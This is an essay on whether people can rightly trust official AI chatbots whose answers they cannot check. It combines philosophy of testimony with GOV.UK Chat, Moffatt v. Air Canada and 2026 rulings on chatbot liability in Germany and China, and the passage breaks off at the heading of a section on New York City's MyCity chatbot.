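# Trusting official AI channels whose answers users cannot check

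## What it means to take an institution's word

An official AI channel is an AI system that an institution places on its own website, app or phone line to answer the public in its name. Airlines, city governments and tax agencies have run them. People use them for information they mean to act on, and most users cannot tell from the answer itself whether it is right, though they can see whose channel it is. Whether that is reason enough to believe the answer is only partly a question about machines. People have always had to take the word of officials, doctors and strangers, and philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what justifies doing so.

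### A question about childcare

The British government's channel is GOV.UK Chat, which uses the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's main website, to answer questions. The Government Digital Service built it and officially launched it in the GOV.UK phone app in May 2026. Childcare features heavily in the publicity. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the launch announcement, lists new parents working out childcare support first among the people the tool had helped in testing. The press release of the same day, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, includes "What free childcare am I entitled to?" as a sample question and puts the possible saving at up to £8,000.

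Suppose a working mother of a two-year-old types that question into the app. An answer appears in about ten seconds, and she would find it very hard to check.

Her question is really several questions, because the government's own list, Best Start in Life's *View All Schemes* (2025), has six schemes whose rules affect one another. Foster, Kennedy and Lewis (2025) describe some of the traps in *Paying for childcare in England*, a briefing for members of Parliament. Parents who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, cannot use Tax-Free Childcare, under which the government adds £2 to every £8 a parent pays in. Working families lose their funded hours if either parent expects an adjusted net income above £100,000. The test looks at each parent separately, so a couple on £95,000 each can qualify while a couple on £101,000 and £20,000 cannot.

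Tax-Free Childcare alone is based on an Act of 75 sections, according to the explanatory notes to the *Childcare Payments Act 2014*. Eight of those sections set out the conditions a parent must meet, but a reader also needs separate regulations for details such as the actual income limit. The funded hours for working families come under further regulations.

Reading this material would take her a morning, which is more time than most questions people ask such an app would justify. Her own question may be worth thousands of pounds, so the morning could be well spent if it settled the matter, but it probably would not. She is not a lawyer, and if her interpretation of the regulations differed from the app's answer, she would have little reason to trust her own.

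The UK government's guidance page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), asks users to double-check answers against the GOV.UK pages that the system used, which are linked in each answer. This is worth doing because it can expose an answer that departs from its source. But users who check this way are still taking the same institution's word. If the page is out of date or omits an exception that applies to them, comparing the answer with it won't reveal the problem.

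### Testimony, warrant, entitlement and defeaters

Philosophers call what the parent relies on *testimony*. The word has nothing especially to do with courts: Robin Hill, writing in Communications of the ACM, uses it for any telling of something by one person to another, in speech or in writing. A government web page counts, and so does a letter from the tax office. (Whether a chatbot's output counts is a dispute of its own.)

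*Warrant* is whatever makes a belief well enough supported to count as knowledge if it is true. A lucky guess can be true without warrant. Warrant may also depend on things the believer cannot see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates this with two cases from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. Wilma has known Fred for years as a reliable man. In the first case, Fred knows that Barney has been at a conference all day and tells her so. In the second, he uncharacteristically makes the story up, and it happens to be true. Wilma hears the same words and takes the same care in both cases, but she seems to gain knowledge only in the first. Likewise, when a parent reads a correct sentence about income limits, whether she knows the limit depends partly on how the sentence came to be there.

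An *entitlement* is a right to believe something without having, or being able to give, an argument for it. Someone who sees a bus coming is entitled to believe that it is coming, even if they have no theory of eyesight. A person can have a right to believe something without knowing it. Wilma did nothing wrong in the second case, and it is natural to think she had every right to her belief, though she did not know.

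A *defeater* is information that removes or weakens the support for a belief. If the parent hears that the rules changed last month, she has a reason to think the answer is false. If she learns instead that the answer came from a three-year-old page, she has a reason to think it is unreliable, whether or not it is true. A defeater can also be defeated. If a neighbour insists that the app is wrong about the free hours, the parent has less reason to doubt the app once she learns that the neighbour lives under the Scottish rules.

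### Reasons first, or trust first

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that people learn by being told. *Testimony* (Gelfert 2018) quotes David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher whom reductionists count as a forerunner, as granting that "no species of reasoning" is "more common, more useful" than reasoning from testimony. The disagreement is about what the hearer must contribute.

Reductionists hold that the support testimony gives ultimately comes from perception, memory and inference. They say a hearer needs positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think the testimony reliable, and must have no unanswered reason to doubt it. They require positive reasons because they worry about gullibility. Without that requirement, a reader could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger merely because nothing counted against the post.

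Global reductionism requires hearers to have reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady, a leading critic, objected that nobody could collect such reasons. If I check Alice's word by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly, I either come back to Alice or never stop. Nor does anyone have time to confirm first-hand a fair sample of what people report about medicine or history. Elizabeth Fricker, herself a reductionist, added that testimony is too mixed to have one level of reliability, since the same friends may be excellent sources on their own taste in music and poor ones on politics. Her local version requires only a reason to trust a particular speaker on a particular subject and occasion.

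The local version has problems too. Small children learn from their parents without having the experience to judge them, so Fricker exempts children while they are developing. Social psychology raises a harder objection, since some evidence suggests that adults are bad at noticing when a particular statement is false. If positive reasons depend on that skill, people have far fewer of them than they suppose. Researchers still disagree about how to read this evidence.

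Non-reductionists do not require positive reasons for believing testimony. They hold that a hearer has a default right to believe what she is told unless she has an undefeated defeater. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, based this right on human nature, because people tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and have some sense of when not to trust. He thought testimony deserves the same initial credit as eyesight. Coady and Tyler Burge defend related views, and Burge treats testimony, like memory, as a way of preserving content. The standard objection is again that this permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines a walker who sees aliens drop a notebook. It appears to be written in English and reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The walker has no defeater, but believing the notebook seems rash. Some non-reductionists respond by requiring the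 hearer to watch for defeaters. This helps with the blogger but perhaps less with the aliens, because the walker would not know what to watch for.

Reductionists and non-reductionists disagree most visibly about trusting strangers. A traveller in a new country asks for directions, and a stranger on the street tells her that her hotel is three blocks away. Most people think she is entitled to believe it. Non-reductionists can easily explain why. Reductionists have to find positive reasons in what she knows of the setting, presumably facts such as how little anyone gains by misdirecting tourists. It is debatable whether such reasons are strong enough.

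For the non-reductionist, the parent has the same default right to believe the department as she has to believe a stranger, and the office adds nothing that she needs. Awkwardly, that right would also cover a convincing fake of a government site until something about it looked wrong. For the reductionist, the office matters because the parent has reasons to trust a department that she lacks for a passer-by. Those reasons are weaker than they seem, because most of what she knows about how departments draft and check their pages comes from other people, often the departments themselves. Her first-hand evidence amounts to a tax code that came out right, or a driving licence that arrived when the website had promised it. Fricker's point about subjects also applies here, since success with licences does not obviously carry over to childcare rules that the government expanded in three steps between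 April 2024 and September 2025.

In practice, both camps would usually let the parent believe a well-run department. Their disagreement starts to matter when the speaker changes. A reductionist will then ask for evidence about the new speaker, while a non-reductionist will ask whether the new arrangement is still a case of someone telling her something. Lackey's view combines the two approaches. The hearer needs only enough reason to make reliance not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. That division seems about right for institutions, since a parent can do little more than confirm that she is on the real site and that nothing looks wrong, while the department can do a great deal to make its pages correct.

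### Hardwig's case for not judging alone

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the American philosopher John Hardwig gave the best-known defence of people in the parent's position. He starts by observing that he believes many things, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, without having the evidence for them. *Epistemic dependence* is this reliance on others for beliefs when one does not have the evidence and often could not assess it.

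Hardwig's argument begins with two people, A and B. A has evidence that gives A good reasons to believe some proposition *p*. B has none of that evidence but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*, because B has grounds for thinking that A carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig holds that B then has good reasons to believe *p* too. These reasons are unusual because, on his account, they are not evidence for *p*. B's discovery that A has evidence does not make the case for *p* any stronger. A chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who holds the evidence, or it supports nothing.

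The most doubtful step in Hardwig's argument is the claim that B's reasons are no evidence for *p*. If a parent learns that a competent tax adviser believes she qualifies, that surely makes it more likely, given what she knows, that she does. Hardwig anticipates this objection in a footnote and says that most of his argument needs only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend on A's, which is hard to deny.

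Hardwig then considers the worst case for B, who has not done the inquiry, could not do it, cannot assess A's evidence and may not even understand it. He thinks B's belief is still rational. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, with the odd result that the more a culture knows, the less rational its members become.

Hardwig argues that a talented person could stop depending on any particular expert by learning the subject, but nobody could do this for every subject. Anyone who tried would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". So a layperson is sometimes more rational if she doesn't make up her own mind. It is sensible for her to consult a second expert about the first, but she then depends on the second expert too.

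In the last part, Hardwig extends this from rational belief to knowledge. His example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team had arrived at a given number. He concludes that either people can know things at second hand or the knower in such cases is the whole community. Official guidance may well have a similar structure. One person drafts the regulations, another works out how to apply them and a third writes the web page, and there may be nobody who could vouch for every line.

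The *Stanford Encyclopedia* lists Hardwig among the non-reductionists, which is a little surprising, because his formula requires B to have good reasons for beliefs about A. Unlike Fricker, Hardwig lets B get those reasons by asking other people, whereas a reductionist would want the chain of reasons to end in something B had observed.

The parent's dependence is less extreme than in Hardwig's case, since she can read and the Act is public. She relies on the department mainly because of the burden of the alternative, and only partly because she could not follow the law. Philosophers still disagree about whether an authority's word should replace a layperson's other reasons, as Linda Zagzebski argues, or be weighed together with them, as Lackey argues. Lackey's position seems better for official advice. The department is the authority on the income rule, but only the parent knows that her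 bonus will take her over the limit, and she should not disregard that because a general answer sounded encouraging.

Hardwig's own remarks suggest a reply to his argument. He accepts that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues, and he remarks that these charges matter less among experts, because a biased colleague "will be found out". If so, the layperson's trust also rested on other people who could catch the expert out and had some reason to do so. Drawing on Hardwig's later work and the sociology of science, Álvarez and Espinosa (2024) argue in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* that scientists can take one another's word because their community has shared norms, rewards those who keep them and punishes those who do not. They contrast trust with mere reliance. A driver relies on a speedometer and is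 unlucky if it fails, whereas a doctor who misses a common disease deserves blame, and the prospect of blame is partly why it was reasonable to trust the doctor.

If this is right, blind trust in an official is reasonable only when someone other than the user can find the official's mistakes and the official has something to lose by making them. The parent does not have to check for herself that these conditions hold.

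### Deciding a matter and reporting it

An answer on an official site has what may be called *institutional authority*, the standing it gets from the body that issues it rather than from its content. Part of that standing comes from the body's power to decide things. People can easily mistake this power for accuracy because a body such as a tax office both decides cases and reports what the rules are.

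HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax office, decides who gets Tax-Free Childcare. Under section 4 of the *Childcare Payments Act 2014*, a parent's declaration that she is eligible is valid only if HMRC "are satisfied" that she is, so HMRC's acceptance is part of what entitles her to the money. A refusal also takes effect, even if it is mistaken. She must ask for a review, normally within 30 days, before she can appeal to a tribunal, and if HMRC misses its own deadline for replying, the law treats the review as having upheld the refusal. HMRC can therefore settle her case for the time being by not replying, even though nobody can learn anything about childcare law from its silence.

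A report of a rule cannot change the rule. If official guidance misstated the income limit, the limit in the regulations would still apply, and a parent who had relied on the guidance would still be over it. The remedies for a wrong report and a wrong decision also differ. The Act lists eleven kinds of decision that a person can appeal against, including a decision that her declaration is invalid, but the list does not include a wrong answer to a question.

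Users have some reason to treat an institution's account of a rule as a forecast of its decision. A body that applies a rule every day is likely to know it well, and if the same body will decide the user's case, its account is a fair guide to what it will do. The account is a less reliable guide when one body answers and another decides. For example, the Government Digital Service runs GOV.UK Chat and HMRC decides on Tax-Free Childcare, but a parent using her phone sees both simply as the government.

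Research by the Government Digital Service suggests that some people trust an AI tool's answers because of the institution that provides them. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reported that some users in the first trial underestimated or dismissed the risk of error because of the "credibility and duty of care" they associated with GOV.UK. Later that year, Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reported that some users thought answers could not be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK, and that the crown logo made the tool seem trustworthy. After the designers rewrote the introductory messages, just under 80% of research participants understood that the tool could be wrong, but about one in five still did not. The posts do not give numbers for the earlier misunderstandings or establish what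 caused them. Some of these users may have been thinking of the state's power, and others of a website that had always been reliable for them. A duty of care is a reason to expect an institution to take trouble over its answers, but those answers can still be wrong.

The institution's own statements about the tool's reliability differ. It promised "clear, reliable answers" in the launch press release, but its guidance page warns that the tool can make mistakes. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that the designers tried not to overstate what it can do. The accountants' institute ICAEW, in *Government’s AI chatbot now available for tax queries*, advised treating its responses with caution, as with any AI tool. Whether the parent has a defeater may depend on which of these she has read.

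The app also differs from the exchanges Hume and Reid had to consider, because no official composes the answer the parent reads. A reductionist can find some positive reasons to trust the system. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy across all topics in the latest pilot results. But that figure comes from the same institution, and the parent cannot use it to work out whether her own answer is among the other 10%. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues compare beliefs formed from chatbots with those formed by reading an instrument such as a thermometer, and argue that the opacity of these systems makes it hard for users to match their trust to the system's trustworthiness.

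Non-reductionists face a different difficulty. They have to settle whether the parent's default right to believe an official extends to a machine that answers in the official's place. Reid based the default right to believe testimony on a human disposition to tell the truth, and the reply to Hardwig relied on sanctions that a person would want to avoid. Álvarez and Espinosa argue that generative AI is outside the social norms that make testimony worth having. But the department that deployed the machine is still subject to those norms, and the parent may be relying on the department all along, since she thinks she is asking the government.

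## Who is speaking when an official chatbot answers: Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada argued, in effect, that a customer who relied on the chatbot on its website had not relied on Air Canada. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in one paragraph, in a dispute over less than a thousand dollars. The tribunal's reasons are a good starting point, but deciding whose statement a chatbot's answer is, if it is anyone's, is harder than that paragraph suggests.

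### A fare for a funeral

These facts come from the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, dated 14 February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that customers who "have already travelled" could still get the reduced rate if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the answer.

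The chatbot's answer contradicted the page it linked to. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer were a link to another Air Canada page, headed "Bereavement travel". Under the policy on that page, customers could not claim the fare once they had completed their travel.

Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and a representative put the reduced fare at about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the representative mentioned whether a customer could apply for the fare afterwards. Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and, a few days later, $845.38 for the flight back. He applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023, after a long exchange of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had given "misleading words". The representative pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt and the airline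 still could not agree on a refund.

### Negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground for the claim. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as one of *negligent misrepresentation*. To succeed, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that its representation was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the representation negligently, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss.

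Rivers based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer. A government answering the public is in a different legal position. The February email and the contradiction between the chatbot's answer and the linked page left little doubt that the answer was misleading.

Air Canada's main argument was that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called it "a remarkable submission". He replied that the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a static page or in a chat window. He could have added that the same argument would cover the employee who quoted $380 over the phone.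 A company can speak only through some person or thing, so if it were responsible for none of them, customers could not rely on anything it told them.

The finding of negligence has less support. Rivers held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he had no evidence about how the airline had built or tested it. He relied on the airline's failure to explain why the "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its site against another. In the commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Canadian technology lawyer Sookman (2024) regrets how little the decision contains on this point.

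On reliance, Rivers held that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that contradicted it, but Rivers did not expect Moffatt to check that page. This is close to the non-reductionist position that a hearer may believe what she is told until she encounters a reason for doubt. A reductionist could reach the same result on the grounds that an airline can be expected to know its own fares. If Moffatt had read the linked page before booking, his claim would have been much weaker. Someone who has two conflicting statements from the same company, and no reason to prefer either, should probably believe neither and ask again.

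To calculate the damages, Rivers took $380 as the reduced fare for each flight, added taxes and charges, and concluded that Moffatt should have paid $979.48. He subtracted this from the $1,630.36 he believed Moffatt had paid, which left $650.88. The two fares in the decision add up to $1,640.36, so the award seems to be ten dollars short. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. The award is supposed to put Moffatt where they would have been without the airline's misstatement, but it left them paying the bereavement fare, much as if the chatbot's answer had been true.

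The decision has limited weight as law because a small-claims ruling does not bind the courts. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* says the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't come from small claims. Air Canada also tried to rely on its tariff, the terms on which it carries passengers, but never produced the relevant part, so the decision leaves open whether contract terms could have protected the airline.

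Nothing in the decision shows that the chatbot used generative AI. Moffatt's conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the answer reads like standard text written in advance. If so, someone at the airline or one of its suppliers wrote the false sentence, and the chat window only displayed it. That would make it much easier to say who is speaking than when a language model composes the sentence.

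### Rulings of 2026

On 12 May 2026 a German court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, ruled against the beauty-treatment company Aesthetify over false chatbot answers that apparently nobody had written. The consumer association that sued, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, has published the judgment on its website. Aesthetify's two managing directors practise at the company as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". In April 2025 a user asked the chatbot whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said they were and offered an appointment. In reply to two further questions, it gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists. Neither man had completed specialist training.

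The company's website had never described the directors as specialists. The company said that a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the website's own texts and FAQs, and that it worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human had decided what it said. The court was willing to assume this was true of each individual answer, but it held that the answers were the company's own conduct because the company had decided to run the chatbot on its site in that form and could control what it produced. After the association's warning letter, the company had the chatbot switched off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter for the German word for "specialist".

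The judges relied on an earlier ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about software that assembled contracts from a user's entries. They acknowledged that people had written that software's building blocks beforehand, which might not be true of a chatbot's sentences, but decided this made no legal difference.

The Hamm court reached much the same result as Rivers, though under different law. The association sought an order to stop a misleading commercial practice, so no customer had to show a loss. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not yet final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the two cases as possible signs that courts will in effect hold companies strictly liable, however careful they were,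 for what chatbots on their own sites state. The law firm knew of no similar American decision, but California passed a law in 2025 that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

Another German case concerned AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows above its search results. In LG München I (2026), a ruling of 28 May, a Munich regional court held Google directly liable for summaries that wrongly connected a publishing house with subscription scams. The court rejected Google's argument that it was only displaying other people's information, because the summaries answered the query in new wording, beginning with "yes", and made connections that none of the linked pages contained. Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement by further research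 does not normally free anyone from liability for it, and that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Rivers had made a similar point about double-checking. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is contesting the decision.

Four days later a Berlin court took a different view of the same feature in a trade-mark case about cheap imitations of branded perfumes. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the judges thought users would see the text as a search format and not as Google's own commercial communication, partly because it kept close to the linked results. The law firm suggests that an output is more likely to count as the provider's own statement the further it moves beyond its sources. This distinction gives little help to an institution whose chatbot draws on the institution's own pages, because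 the chatbot either repeats what the institution has already said or adds something new under its name.

The clearest departure from *Moffatt* is a Chinese case. In June 2025 a man named Liang used an AI app to look up a university, and it invented a campus. When he produced contrary evidence, the app replied that it would compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue, which he did. According to Sixth Tone, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the AI could not make legally binding expressions of intent by itself, and that its developer had not authorised it to express intent on the company's behalf. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* adds that the court dismissed the claim in January 2026 and that neither side appealed.

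The Hangzhou ruling conflicts with *Moffatt* less than it appears to. Liang was using a general AI app, and the university had no part in its answers. Part of his claim also rested on a promise that would have created a new obligation, while Moffatt's rested on a report of the airline's existing policy. A court can consistently hold that a chatbot cannot commit a company to new payments and that the company is responsible for the chatbot's statements about existing fares.

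### Instruments and quasi-testimony

A ruling on liability does not settle who has spoken, because a company can be liable without having said anything, as a shop can be for a wet floor. Negligent misrepresentation does require a representation, so Rivers had to treat the chatbot's answer as Air Canada's, but he did not need to explain how a company makes a statement through a machine.

Most philosophers of testimony would deny that the chatbot itself can testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this to three common assumptions. A testifier must intend to convey something, be assessable as a rational and responsible agent, and be something we can trust, not merely rely on. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony" because they sound like somebody making a statement when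 nobody is. Yet she does not think a traveller who learns this loses her basis for believing the announcement.

One alternative is to treat a chatbot's output like a thermometer reading. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, starts from the philosopher Ernest Sosa's account, in which a belief based on an instrument is justified only if the instrument is reliable and the user has some non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as past results or other people's word. Freiman and Boaz Miller object that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so Sosa's condition would leave almost every such belief unjustified. Iizuka replies that people do not read instruments so literally. Someone who sees a clock showing six seconds past 1:55 normally concludes that it is about 1:55, and a clock that is always ten minutes fast is useful to an owner who knows it. On this view, an instrument needs to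 be stable, and the user interprets its output.

Freiman also objects that thermometers do not produce sentences, so a theory designed for dials does not explain how a user comes to believe the content of a sentence. He and Miller had called machine output of this kind "quasi-testimony". He now prefers "AI-testimony", which requires that the output has propositional content, that no other human is directly involved in producing and delivering it, and that it seems to the recipient like something a human would say. The Hamm chatbot's answers would probably qualify, but Air Canada's would not if an employee had written the text.

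Iizuka classifies beliefs by what the user does, which avoids the question of what the machine is. A user who takes an output at face value regards the system as a testifier, while one who corrects for its known quirks regards it as an instrument. For example, a translator who knows which technical terms ChatGPT tends to get wrong and replaces them is regarding it as an instrument.

By this test Moffatt regarded the chatbot as a testifier, and most users of official channels presumably do the same. They have little choice, because people learn a system's quirks by asking the same thing repeatedly or comparing answers with others, and someone booking a flight to a funeral asks once. The airline can discover these quirks much more easily, since it can test the chatbot as often as it likes.

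Iizuka also has a simple model of users who take answers at face value but can filter out some of the bad ones. Let *a* be the probability that an answer is true, and *b* the probability that the user judges it correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a belief she forms in this way is true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

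With *a* at 60% and *b* at 90%, this comes to about 93%, so a good filter can make a mediocre source useful. But if the user cannot tell true answers from false ones, *b* is 50% and the formula reduces to *a*, so her beliefs are exactly as reliable as the system. The same is true if she accepts everything. In both cases, the reliability of her beliefs depends entirely on the work of whoever runs the channel.

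### A fiction users go along with

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) notes that leading theories of meaning imply that a chatbot's output means nothing. The system has no communicative intentions, follows no conventions that it could have chosen to break, and may lack the right causal connections to the things its words seem to be about. Yet people plainly learn from chatbots. Mallory's solution is that the outputs are literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful. Users make believe that the system is a character who speaks.

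Users can play along with a chatbot to learn about the world. Mallory illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, in which someone explains where the town of Crotone is by saying that it lies on the arch of the Italian boot. The listener imagines Italy as a boot to learn something true about Italy. Mallory thinks this kind of pretence explains users' behaviour better than supposing that they are all deluded about what they are talking to.

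The theory is a strained, though perhaps not impossible, description of the Moffatt case. Moffatt spent over $1,600 relying on the answer and later produced it as evidence, but Mallory could reply that people also act on what they learn from the boot. The larger difficulty is that the same sentence about 90 days would be literally meaningful on the "Bereavement travel" page and only fictionally meaningful in the chat window, although the airline published both and a customer would use them in the same way. Even if the exchange was make-believe, Air Canada supplied the prop so that customers could learn its real fares from it, so it still seems to be the airline's job to make the prop accurate.

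### Does the chatbot assert anything?

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take seriously the possibility that the chatbot itself makes assertions. Developers tune some models to give true and informative answers, so informing people is arguably part of the models' function. Users and researchers distinguish a chatbot's factual answers from its stories, and worry about falsehoods only in the factual answers. Chatbots also defend, explain and withdraw what they have stated, as people are expected to do with their assertions. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, notes that users take part in these exchanges by arguing with chatbots and accepting their corrections, which they don't do with instruments such as thermometers.

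Some objections are that chatbots may not understand their sentences, may lack beliefs and intentions, and may be unable to keep track of what their listeners think. The objection that matters most for official channels comes from Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who argue that an asserter must be open to sanction. As Williams and Bayne report it, this test has three conditions: listeners must keep track of the asserter's credibility, the asserter must be sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility must be bad for the asserter. Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots meet the first condition, and that some may meet the second because human ratings shape their behaviour in training, but that current chatbots fail the third. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting bad readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism but isn't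 harmed by it. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have interests that a loss of credibility could damage.

Williams and Bayne accept much of this but deny that assertion is all or nothing. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, though she may have only a partial grasp of the words and no reputation to lose. They call this *proto-assertion* and put chatbots in the same broad category. In their view, a system that meets two of Butlin and Viebahn's three conditions has some of what assertion requires.

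This account seems reasonable for chatbots in general. But it helps Moffatt very little, since people do not make financial decisions on a toddler's word unless an adult vouches for it. The third condition is also the one that gives a listener some protection, because a speaker who would lose something by being wrong has a reason to be careful.

Air Canada does have something to lose, because customers can stop believing its website and a tribunal can make it pay. Aesthetify changed its chatbot soon after receiving the association's letter, and under the judgment it risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each new violation. A company's owners and managers care what happens to it and can change what it does. That is probably enough to make sanctions work, even though a company is not conscious either and, on Butlin and Viebahn's suggestion, might also have no interests of its own.

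### Speaking through a proxy

If the institution is the party that can be sanctioned, it is natural to say that the institution makes the assertion and the chatbot is its proxy. Williams and Bayne credit the idea to Philip Nickel, who gives the example of a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The girl speaks, but the request is her father's. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious principal, the person or body a proxy speaks for. They concede that the principal is easier to identify when an organisation uses a system to speak for it, as when a police department lets software issue traffic fines. Official channels are cases of this kind.

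Philosophers have explained in some detail how a human proxy speaks for a group. On Kirk Ludwig's account, a spokesperson's words count as the group's announcement because the members accept a rule that gives her this role, much as a rule makes an umpire's raised finger count as a dismissal in cricket. All members, even those who do not know the announcement is happening, contribute to it by accepting the rule. Jennifer Lackey holds that the group itself does the asserting. In the central case, someone with authority to speak for a group reasonably intends to convey information and does so by virtue of that authority. She argues that a group can assert something that no individual asserts. A press officer who announces that her company's product is safe may have no opinion on the matter, and it is the company that has to answer for the claim.

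Both accounts partly fit Air Canada. The airline gave the chatbot a role by putting it on its site to answer customers' questions, and customers understood this. Ludwig's rules could presumably assign such a role to a thing, as happens with a departure board. Lackey's claim that a group can assert what none of its members asserts fits a case like Hamm, since nobody at Aesthetify had ever called the directors specialists. But her account also requires a spokesperson who intends to convey the information, and on most views a chatbot has no such intention.

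One could attribute the intention behind the chatbot's answer to Air Canada, which presumably intended the chatbot to convey its fare policy. Authority to speak on a subject usually covers mistakes about it. When an employee misstates the policy over the phone, people still take her to be speaking for the airline, even though it did not authorise the mistake. On a strict reading, the chatbot's answer fell outside what the airline intended because it misstated the policy, but that reading would also exclude the employee's answer.

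Butlin and Viebahn raise a harder problem by comparing chatbots with human proxies. Some proxies simply read out a script, so the principal makes the assertion. Others can choose what to say, but they have to understand their principal's position, and people can criticise them personally for misrepresenting it. A chatbot that composes its own sentences seems to fit neither description, because nobody wrote the script and the system may not understand anything.

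Because a spokesperson understands what she is asked and told to say, she can notice when a question falls outside her brief or her instructions conflict, and check with the office before answering. When she does answer, at least one person has considered the sentence and thought it fit to say, which may not have been true in Hamm.

That leaves the question of whether an institution can authorise in advance sentences that nobody there has seen. The mere fact that nobody has seen them is no obstacle. No manager approved the $380 quotation before the representative gave it over the phone, and nobody doubts that it came from Air Canada. People can also bind themselves to content they do not know. Someone who signs a cheque and leaves the amount blank takes responsibility for whatever figure the other person writes in, at least within the limits of what they had agreed. An institution that invites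 the public to ask a system about its rules seems to do something similar. It takes responsibility for the answers, even if it would have rejected some of them had it read them first. (What it ought to know before doing this, and whether a disclaimer changes matters, are separate questions.)

The authorisation must have limits, or anyone who could coax a strange sentence out of a chatbot could make it count as the institution's statement. The best limit is probably what a reasonable user would take the channel to be for. Moffatt asked an airline's support chatbot an ordinary question about fares. By contrast, Liang had already caught the app in an error when it offered him compensation, and few people would think that a developer had given its software power to settle claims. This test depends on what the institution has publicly invited people to do, so the institution cannot avoid responsibility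 for a wrong answer by saying afterwards that it meant something else.

Authorising a chatbot's answers in advance makes the institution responsible for them, but it doesn't give anyone grounds for thinking they are true. When a human spokesperson answers, the institution is responsible and people usually also have grounds to believe her, because the institution has told her the policy and she remembers it. An institution can be responsible for a generated answer without users having such grounds, which have to come from how it built and tested the system.

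Suppose Air Canada's policy had allowed claims after travel, making the chatbot's answer correct. Moffatt would have had the same right to believe the answer and to hold the airline responsible for it. It is less clear whether Moffatt would have known it was true. Moffatt probably would have if the airline had checked the chatbot's answers against its policy. But if a careless process had produced a true answer by luck, Moffatt would have been in the same position as Wilma, who believed a usually reliable friend when he made up something that happened to be true.

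## Official answers with a disclaimer attached: New York City's MyCity chatbot

An institution that puts a chatbot on its website takes responsibility for answers that nobody there has read. Many institutions try to disclaim some of that responsibility, usually in a line or two of text near the chat box. New York City did this with a chatbot for business owners, and strengthened the disclaimer after reporters found the chatbot advising people to break the law.

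### From launch to removal

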